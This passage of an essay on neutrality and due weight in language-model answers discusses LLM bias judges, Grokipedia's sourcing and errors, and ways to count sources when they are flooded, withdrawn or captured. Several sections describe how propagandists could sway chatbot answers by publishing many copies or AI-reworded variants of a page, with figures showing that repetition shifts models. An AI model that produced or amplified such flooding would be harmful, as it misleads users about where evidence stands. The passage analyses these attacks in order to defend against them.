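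Sonnet disagreed with Wikipedia's editors on 27% of the 81 political sentences, a little less than its overall rate of 31%. It disagreed on 64% of the medical ones, but there were only 14 of these.

In a later test using whole articles, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), four models judged articles about 1,394 ministers and other members of government. Each model rated every article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the person to strongly biased in their favour, using a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's. The judges differed widely in strictness. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek V4 Pro rated 87% neutral, with Grok 4 and Mistral Medium 3.5 in between. They rarely disagreed about the direction of a bias, but an estimate of how common bias was would depend heavily on which model was used.

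When the researchers repeated the test on 200 articles without the definition, 86% of the ratings were identical. Either the models already applied this standard of neutrality or they made little use of the definition. Nobody has checked these ratings against people's judgments, so the test can't show which model was most accurate. None of the three studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

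### What a single sentence can't show

Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that they tested only one part of the neutrality policy, biased language. It suits this kind of experiment because a model can judge it without outside information. But a model that checked sentences one at a time would miss violations of due weight, another part of the policy. For example, "Russia regards Crimea as part of its territory" is a neutral sentence, but an article with twenty sentences like it and one about Ukraine's position would break the policy.

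To detect the problem, a judge would need information about what reliable sources publish on Crimea and how much support each view has among them. The whole-article test asked its judges to consider whether articles presented views proportionally but gave them no sources for comparison, so they had to rely on their training data. For a minor politician, that data may contain little more than the person's Wikipedia article, and for a well-covered dispute it may include material a government has put on the web.

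Researchers could test this ability directly by giving a model a fixed set of sources and two articles, one that reflects the sources fairly and one that gives a fringe view half the space in equally polite language. A model that can't tell the two articles apart shouldn't grade answers for balance, even if it's good at spotting loaded adjectives.

### An encyclopedia written by a model

The language model Grok chooses the sources and writes the articles for Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and now claims more than six million on its home page. Adair (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that Musk said programmers had told the model to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". Wikipedia's licence allows this kind of copying.

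Readers can't edit Grokipedia, but they can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that Grok usually decided within about three minutes in the first few months. The decisions stopped around 24 April 2026 without an announcement. By August more than 13,000 suggestions were pending, including several to mention that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had gone public in June. The log of past decisions had also become unreliable after a mass rewrite in March, showing many accepted suggestions as rejected even where the article still seemed to include them. Adair reports that updates resumed in late September.

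xAI hasn't published a definition of neutrality to set beside Wikipedia's. Musk's main complaint concerns sources. He has called Wikipedia "an extension of legacy media propaganda" because its editors accept mainstream news outlets as reliable. In the terms used for moving a baseline, he is alleging capture, and Grokipedia replaces Wikipedia's public procedure for judging sources with a private one.

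The Wikipedia editor Rhododendrites (2025), in *With Grokipedia, top-down control of knowledge is new again*, asked Grok how that procedure works. Grok produced a table that put official records and other primary documents at the top, with the Kremlin's website as an example for historical events. Another editor, HaeB, objected that models can't reliably describe their own workings, then asked much the same question and got a very different table. HaeB is right that the table is poor evidence. Rhododendrites replied that anyone who reads a few dozen Grokipedia articles can see how heavily they use primary sources. If so, governments and companies can influence Grokipedia more easily than Wikipedia, because they can publish the primary sources themselves.

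### How it compares with Wikipedia

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that more than half of Grokipedia's entries largely followed Wikipedia's, and that the heavily rewritten ones were often about sensitive topics. Ruwiki's changes were similarly concentrated on sensitive topics.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found that Grokipedia's articles were longer than Wikipedia's and had many more citations, to sources of every quality. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* quotes figures from Mantzarlis showing that nearly 22% of Grokipedia's articles on controversial subjects relied on blacklisted sources, compared with 2% of Wikipedia's. Wikipedia has an advantage on this measure because its software stops editors from linking to blacklisted sites. But DiResta also describes an effect on the content. Grokipedia, which was meant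 to be more neutral than Wikipedia, created false balance by giving discredited researchers so much room that readers could come away unsure whether vaccines cause autism, which they don't.

The four judges in the study by Vlahos and colleagues found bias in 39% of their ratings of Grokipedia articles and 30% of their ratings of Wikipedia articles. Articles in both encyclopedias were more often too favourable to politicians than too harsh. Grokipedia favoured members of economically right-wing parties and was less favourable to supporters of LGBT equality. Wikipedia favoured supporters of LGBT equality and, slightly, supporters of open immigration. Grokipedia's strongest lean was almost three times as large as Wikipedia's, but it still amounted to only about a fifth of a point on the five-point scale for a typical difference between parties.

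Even Grok rated Grokipedia as slightly less neutral than Wikipedia, classifying 66% of Grokipedia's articles as neutral and 70% of Wikipedia's. Vlahos and colleagues take this as evidence that the slant is in the articles and not in the judges. It is some evidence, but the judges were probably all trained on Wikipedia, so they may all take its biographies as the norm.

Grokipedia has some defenders, though most have reservations. DiResta and Robertson think that many of its articles are thorough and well structured, and that an encyclopedia written with AI could cover far more subjects if people stayed involved. Adair, a journalism professor who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, thinks Grokipedia is good at finding obscure details and can add balance. His own Wikipedia biography has no errors, but also no criticism of his work.

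The details are often wrong, however. Adair found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him, and a second article merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Both articles were labeled as fact-checked by Grok. In *Grokipedia*, Sanger traced several errors in the first version to bad sources and wrote that Grok lacked the judgment to question them. His criticism carries some weight because he is one of Wikipedia's harshest critics and might have been expected to welcome a rival.

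### How far chatbots cite it

According to *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026), the marketing company Ahrefs counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia in AI answers in March 2026. Most of the Grokipedia citations came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had 70 times as many citations as Grokipedia but more than 1,600 times as many visits from search engines, so relative to Wikipedia, Grokipedia was much more successful at reaching chatbots than at reaching people.

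Estimates of how often ChatGPT cites Grokipedia vary widely. Ahrefs earlier found it in about 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or nearly 2%, according to a Verge report quoted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. Storyboard18 reports that Profound, another marketing firm, put it at 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's citations. Part of the gap arises because one answer can contain many citations, but the firms must also have used very different prompts.

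Grokipedia's share has probably fallen since. Google began ranking it much lower around the start of February 2026, and Peec AI, which sells tools for tracking chatbot citations, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI products cited it less at exactly the same time. Peec AI attributes this to chatbots finding many of their sources through search engines. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) reported further falls in April and August. Wikipedia was still the site ChatGPT cited most in November, according to *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2026).

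This was a good result for anyone worried about Grokipedia, but it depended on Google. A single Google ranking decision seems to have changed which sources several chatbots draw on by default, including one from a competitor, and their users had no way of knowing.

### When models learn from models

Grok was trained partly on Wikipedia and then used to rewrite Wikipedia's articles for Grokipedia, which is on the open web. Other chatbots can now retrieve the rewritten articles, and future models may be trained on them. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that some Grokipedia articles cited conversations with the Grok chatbot, which means they used the model's own output as evidence.

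One mistake can look like several independent reports. Suppose a chatbot reads Grokipedia and tells a student that Bill Adair of PolitiFact once managed the Chicago White Sox. The student repeats this in a blog post, and Grok finds the post while updating the article. The claim now appears to have two sources, but both come from the same confusion between two men. Wikipedia's editors can make this mistake too, but a model can make it across millions of articles without anyone reading them.

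If a government got its slanted account of a war into Grokipedia, chatbots could repeat that account and cite Grokipedia as the source. A citation to an encyclopedia looks more respectable than a link to a state news agency.

Researchers also worry about model collapse, in which models that train on too much model-written text get gradually worse. Gizmodo raised this concern when ChatGPT began citing Grokipedia. At launch, Grokipedia's robots.txt file restricted rival companies' crawlers but not xAI's own, according to PPC Land. If those companies follow the file, Grok is the model most exposed to training on Grokipedia.

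### Wikipedia's rule on generated text

In March 2026 Wikipedia adopted a rule against text generated by language models. Its editors had been moving that way for some time. In November 2025 Rhododendrites wrote that Wikipedia had developed "something of an allergy" to chatbots, and that people who used them to write or illustrate articles, or to prepare arguments for talk pages, risked a ban. Editors still accepted a few other AI tools.

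The experiments support some caution. A model that changes fourteen words when four would be enough gives volunteers more to check, and its additions may have no source. The same invented detail would also do far more damage on Wikipedia than on Grokipedia, because Wikipedia is cited much more often.

A strict rule also has drawbacks. Rhododendrites thinks Wikipedia may be missing chances to get more done with the volunteers it has, and Adair argues that overworked editors could use AI to find facts their articles lack. An editor could do this without publishing generated text by asking a model what an article leaves out, reading the sources it suggests and writing the addition by hand. This would also leave someone who has read the sources to decide due weight.

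## Ways to define weight when the sources are being moved

A developer who wants a model to give each view proportionate room has to decide what to count. OpenAI's Model Spec names acceptance and evidence but gives no method for measuring either. A specification could use any of these definitions of a view's weight:

- **Share of all pages.** The fraction of pages on the subject that support the view.
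- **Share of pages from graded sources.** The same fraction, counting only outlets that a stated procedure has accepted.
- **Share of independent origins.** The fraction of original reports or arguments that support the view, with all copies of one report counted once.
- **Range of reasonable positions.** No fraction at all. The answer includes every view that passes a test of reasonableness.

### A worked example

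In this invented example, 100 pages discuss a border clash, each written independently and published by an outlet that graders accept. Of these, 70 support account A and 30 support account B. Three things could then happen, each starting from the same 100 pages.

In the first case, B's supporters post 200 copies of one new page. A now has 70 of 300 pages, or 23%. The copies add only one origin, so A still has 70 of 101 origins, or 69%.

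In the second case, 60 of A's pages become closed to crawlers. That leaves 10 pages for A and 30 for B, so A falls to 25%. Removing copies doesn't help because there are none.

In the third case, B's supporters take control of the grading panel and strike out 50 of A's pages. A then has 20 of the 50 pages that still count, or 40%.

| Definition | Start | After flooding | After withdrawal | After capture |
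|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all pages | 70% | 23% | 25% | 70% |
| Share of pages from graded sources | 70% | 70% if the copies are on unaccepted sites, 23% if on accepted ones | 25% | 40% |
| Share of independent origins | 70% | 69% | 25% | 70% |
| Range of reasonable positions | A and B | A and B | A and B | A and B |

The range is the same in every column because it contains so little information. It would list A and B the same way even if the pages had split 99 to 1. But if the captured panel had struck out every page for A, a model that looked for reasonable views only in graded sources would have left A out of the range.

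Grading protects against flooding only if the copies stay on sites that the graders reject. It would exclude most of the Pravda network's own domains, but not a government script printed in accepted newspapers. A developer could count origins only among sources that the graders accept. A's share would then stay at about 70% after either kind of flooding, but would still fall to 40% after capture. No way of counting shares resists withdrawal, because pages that a crawler can't read are missing from the count, as if nobody had written them.

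### Counting copies once

Counting by origin resembles an idea from voting theory. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) discusses independence of clones, which means that adding a near-identical option to a vote never changes the result, and false-name-proofness, which means that nobody gains by taking part several times under different names. An organisation that publishes the same story through a hundred domains is trying to gain in this second way.

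Language models don't seem to count sources by origin unless someone trains them to. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, place or event, such as different dates of birth. They attributed each table to an invented source. The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users.

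The researchers then showed the social media user's table twice, attributing it to the same user both times, and every model switched to favouring it. When they put two users' names above a single table, the models still favoured the government. Repeated text moved the answers by about 30 percentage points on average, while a second named source without repeated text moved them by about 6.

Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Training one small model further and giving it a prompt about credibility cut the effect by almost 80%. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and had to answer without reasoning step by step, so current chatbots may do better. The preference for government sources is a separate problem on a subject like Crimea, where the main parties are two governments.

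Copies can also distort the later stage of training, in which people compare answers. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) explains that the standard method in effect ranks answers by their average win rate against the others. Suppose graders prefer answer X to Y 60% of the time, X to Z 60% of the time, and Y to Z 75% of the time. X ranks first, with an average of 60% to Y's 57.5%. Adding a reworded copy of Z raises Y's average to 63% and leaves X's at 60%, so Y now ranks first even though the graders' preferences haven't changed. The paper solves this by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, and proves that near-copies then make little difference. A developer could weight web pages in a similar way.

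Finding copies on the web is harder, because pages often don't credit the source they copied. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposes looking for shared mistakes. Good sources often agree because they are right, but they rarely make the same mistake independently. Suppose sources are wrong a fifth of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of what it publishes. By the paper's formula, one shared correct answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while one shared error multiplies them by 40. One disagreement divides them by five.

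The method relies on identifying wrong answers, so it alternates between estimating who copied and estimating what is true. That suits facts such as where a researcher works. People disagree about which claims about Crimea's legal status are errors, but a shared mistranslation or misspelt village name could still indicate copying. Dong and colleagues also point out that matching content doesn't show who copied whom, and that some copiers check or add to what they copy.

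*When experts disagree* (2006), a philosophy paper, rejects the general principle that agreement adds nothing unless it is independent. A repeated claim is some extra evidence if the person repeating it would have been less likely to do so had it been false. A newspaper that drops dubious agency reports therefore adds a little support to the ones it prints. The Pravda network republishes nearly everything it finds, so its copies add essentially none. A strict count by origin ignores this difference, but that is a small loss for a rule that is much harder to manipulate by publishing many copies.

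The more serious weakness is that a language model can write 200 articles with different wording and different invented details. If a developer counted each as a new origin, A's share would fall to 23% again. An origin has to be a person or organisation that did some reporting or made an argument, and someone has to check that this person or organisation exists. The developer also needs software that recognises the same point in different words. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tests this ability. It takes arguments from the debate site Kialo and discussions from Reddit, expands each opinion into several versions, and has models count the distinct opinions.

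### The range of reasonable positions

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) calls the range-based approach Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. The paper defines an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. An Overton-pluralistic model includes every reasonable answer in its response.

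"Russia governs Crimea" is a correct answer by this definition, so a model can state it without giving an alternative. There are at least two reasonable answers to the question of whose territory Crimea is, since millions of people hold each one. But a false belief also counts as reasonable under this definition if enough people hold it and the evidence against it isn't conclusive. A government that convinced its citizens of such a belief could get it into the model's answers. Developers can add restrictions to prevent this, but then they are judging the views themselves.

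Sorensen and his co-authors describe distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as some population does. If 70% of people supported A, the model would answer "A" in 70% of conversations. This differs from due weight, though the two are easy to confuse, because most users would see only one side and the proportions would come from opinion rather than sources.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that later training already moves models towards covering a range of views, by replacing varied answers with longer ones that combine information from several. To measure how much of the range models cover, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant answered three of 60 questions in their own words and rated how well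 eight models' answers represented their view. Participants also voted on each other's statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted an answer as covering a group's view if the group's average rating of it was at least 4 out of 5.

Poole-Dayan and her co-authors found six views on gun control. An answer that reflected only the most popular view, held by about 61% of participants, and another held by about 5% would cover two of the six and score 0.33. They also calculate a version that weights each view by the number of people who hold it, which gives the same answer a score of 0.66. A developer who picks one of these scores as a target is choosing whether to count the views an answer covers or the people who hold them.

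The models covered between 35% and 41% of views on average, and all eight together covered 69%. They are now at least a year and a half old, so current models may cover more. Among the seven models that an earlier study rated for political slant, the ones that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer views. The correlation was only -0.41, which could easily be chance with so few models, but a link is plausible because a bland, inoffensive centrist answer leaves out most of what people think.

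Surveys have an advantage when the web is under attack, because publishing 200 copies of a page doesn't directly change anyone's answer. But the result depends on whom the researchers ask. The range of opinion about Crimea would differ between Moscow, Kyiv and Chicago, and some answers could put a person in Moscow in prison. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and found none meeting their criteria that measured Overton coverage by country or subgroup. Nobody in that literature has established what a range that includes both Russians and Ukrainians would look like.

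Coverage scores have other weaknesses:

- Longer answers tend to score higher, as *VITAL* (2025) found with health questions. Developers can now train even a small model to cover several views, by the method in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), and a poorly designed reward could teach it to ramble.
- Coverage falls once a user reveals a belief, according to *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. A supporter of Russia's war might therefore see fewer views than a stranger would.
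- A model has to notice that a question is disputed. Fane and Surdeanu, in *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, collected 1,139 disputed factual claims from Wikidata, a database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. None of the four models they tested acknowledged the disputes reliably, and having the models reason first did more harm than good.

Presenting a range of views can also create false balance, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a model could state how much support each view has, although models in 2024 were bad at this. In principle, a model can cover a range and also get the proportions right. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) measured both in book reviews written by models. Gemini 2.5, prompted to write as different people, covered 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised and came closest to their proportions.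 But stating each view's support requires a way to measure it, so a developer who starts with a range still has to choose one of the other definitions.

### Who loses under each definition

A small community publishes few pages and has few reporters, so any definition based on share gives it little room. Grading can make this worse. Schuster and colleagues note that institutions tend to reproduce society's inequalities, and that people from marginalised groups can be more credible than the official account of their situation. The range protects these groups best, but it equally protects a fringe theory with a similar number of followers. Requiring a minimum level of support would exclude many fringe theories, but also some small minorities.

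New evidence also gets too little weight. Suppose a reporter obtains military records showing that account A of the border clash is false. The report counts as one page and one origin against 70, so B's share barely changes. Wikipedia accepts delays like this because its editors can't assess the records themselves. A model might be able to, and a specification could require it to describe strong new evidence prominently even when few sources reflect it yet. None of the four definitions accounts for the quality of the evidence, so each needs a rule like this. The rule would also give forgers a reason to produce impressive-looking records, so the model should say whether anyone independent has examined the records.

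In a language with few sources, every share is unstable. If only three independent outlets have covered the clash, two for A and one for B, A has 67%. One fake outlet for B lowers that to 50%, while one new origin in the larger example moved A by less than a point. Fewer people can read the language and grade its outlets, and a faction can take over a small group more easily, as happened on Croatian Wikipedia. A model answering in such a language should probably also use sources in other languages, and report the number of outlets instead of a percentage.

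For most questions, I expect the best default is to count independent origins among graded sources, with the range of views as a minimum so that no serious view is left out.

 That combination resists flooding well but remains open to withdrawal and capture.

### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues would expect any such choice to be contestable. They argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since a moderate view between left and right is itself a position, and that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because a developer's intentions are hidden and the political effects of an answer are uncertain. Even a model that was balanced on average would sometimes give a slanted answer, because its output varies at random.

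These arguments rule out a definition of weight that everyone would accept as neutral, but some definitions are still better than others. Copying one page 200 times adds no new information about the border clash, so a measure that drops A from 70% to 23% in response has a fault that supporters of both A and B could recognise.

Fisher and her co-authors propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Three of them apply to single answers and have come up already: refusal, avoidance and reasonable pluralism, which is close to Overton pluralism. The other five are:

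- **Output transparency:** labelling a slanted answer as slanted.
- **Uniform neutrality:** treating users and similar topics the same way, whoever is asking.
- **Reflective neutrality:** matching each user's own politics.
- **System transparency:** publishing a model's known biases and where they may come from.
- **Neutrality through diversity:** having many models with different slants, so that users can compare them or choose one.

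They rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, and none does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user agency. But it doesn't protect against moved sources, because every user would get the same distorted account. Diversity among models helps only if their baselines differ. If ten companies trained on the same crawl after A's publishers had left it, all ten could give A a weight of 25%.

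Transparency is more useful here, because it lets users know that the sources have changed. Fisher and her co-authors suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" that would describe a model's leanings on several dimensions, its training data and the people who developed and tested it, with separate labels for different countries and languages. They also warn that a biased model can influence the political decisions of people who know about the bias, so a label can't replace fixing the baseline.

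### Safeguards

**Dated baselines.** A developer can keep a dated record of the sources on a subject and compare later crawls with it. In the example, a record from before the withdrawal would still show A at 70%. But an old record misses new evidence. If 30 new independent reports supported B, A's proper share would be 70 of 130, or 54%, and the old record would still put it at 70%. The record is therefore more useful for detecting changes than as a permanent standard. When the shares change sharply, someone should find out whether the cause is new reporting, copying or missing pages.

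**Licensed access to closed sources.** Developers can pay for access to pages whose publishers block crawlers. If a developer licensed 30 of the 60 closed pages, A would have 40 of 70, or 57%. This is the most direct remedy for withdrawal, though it can't recover what a censor has deleted. Small developers may not be able to afford licenses, and large publishers in major languages are the most likely to get contracts. Developers could reduce that bias by choosing outlets that fill gaps in the baseline rather than those with the most readers.

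Developers can ask a model **the same question in several languages**. Large differences between the answers can reveal that someone has moved the sources in one language, as the comparisons of Chinese and English answers did, but they don't show which answer is better. Developers should avoid averaging the results. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case in which 80% of one group and 20% of another prefer an option, and a model reverses the two figures. If the groups are the same size, the model's overall figure is still correct, at 50%. A model that exaggerated Russia's case in Russian and Ukraine's case in Ukrainian could look balanced for the same reason.

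**Disclosure of sources in the answer.** A model that searches the web can report how many independent origins it found and what it couldn't read. After the withdrawal in the example, it might write, "I found 40 independent reports, and 30 of them support B. I can no longer read another 60 that supported A last year." This note is far more informative than a list of links, but it depends on the dated record, and a model that answers from training alone can't produce it reliably. Many users will skip the note, so the main answer has to be sound without it.

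**A public grading record with outside appeal.** Graders can publish each decision with its date and reasons, and let people they didn't appoint hear appeals. Anyone reading the record in the example would see that the panel had struck out 50 pages and that all of them supported A. The panel would have to explain this, though it might have a good explanation. Publishing the record also shows propagandists which outlets are worth buying or imitating. Graders may need to stay anonymous if a government could punish them, which makes it harder for outsiders to check for conflicts of interest.

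### The objection about certifiers

All these safeguards depend on someone's judgement. Someone has to choose the baseline date, decide which closed publishers to license, judge whether two pages share an origin, and appoint the people who hear appeals. A critic could say that this only replaces the dispute about Crimea with a dispute about these choices. Fisher and her co-authors likewise leave open whether governments, companies, users or others should decide what goes on their label.

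Every procedure requires some trust, as the objection says, but many of the questions certifiers face are easier to settle than the original one. People who disagree about Crimea can still agree that one page copied another, or that a newspaper blocked a crawler in March. Evidence of extra accounts, which is similarly easy to agree on, helped get Croatian Wikipedia's leading administrator banned.

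A developer can also avoid relying on a single certifier by calculating several measures and publishing them all. After the flooding in the example, A has 23% of pages and 69% of origins, which suggests copying. After the capture, it has 70% of all pages and 40% of graded ones, which suggests a need to check the graders. A gap doesn't prove wrongdoing, since honest graders who removed 50 bad pages would produce the same figures. After the withdrawal, all three shares are 25%, and only the dated record shows that anything happened. An attacker who wanted to escape notice would have to move several of these measures together, which should be much harder than moving one.

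This protection is weaker if the same people control the measures. One company might keep the baseline, detect the copies and appoint the graders, or a government might license all the organisations that do these jobs. Splitting the jobs between bodies in different countries with different funders would help, although they could still all miss the same things.

A certifier can't supply articles that people were too frightened to write. When a law has silenced them, a model can at least report that law, which is usually public and easy to cite. For example, an answer about Russian opinion on the war in Ukraine could mention that Russia can jail people who publicly oppose it.
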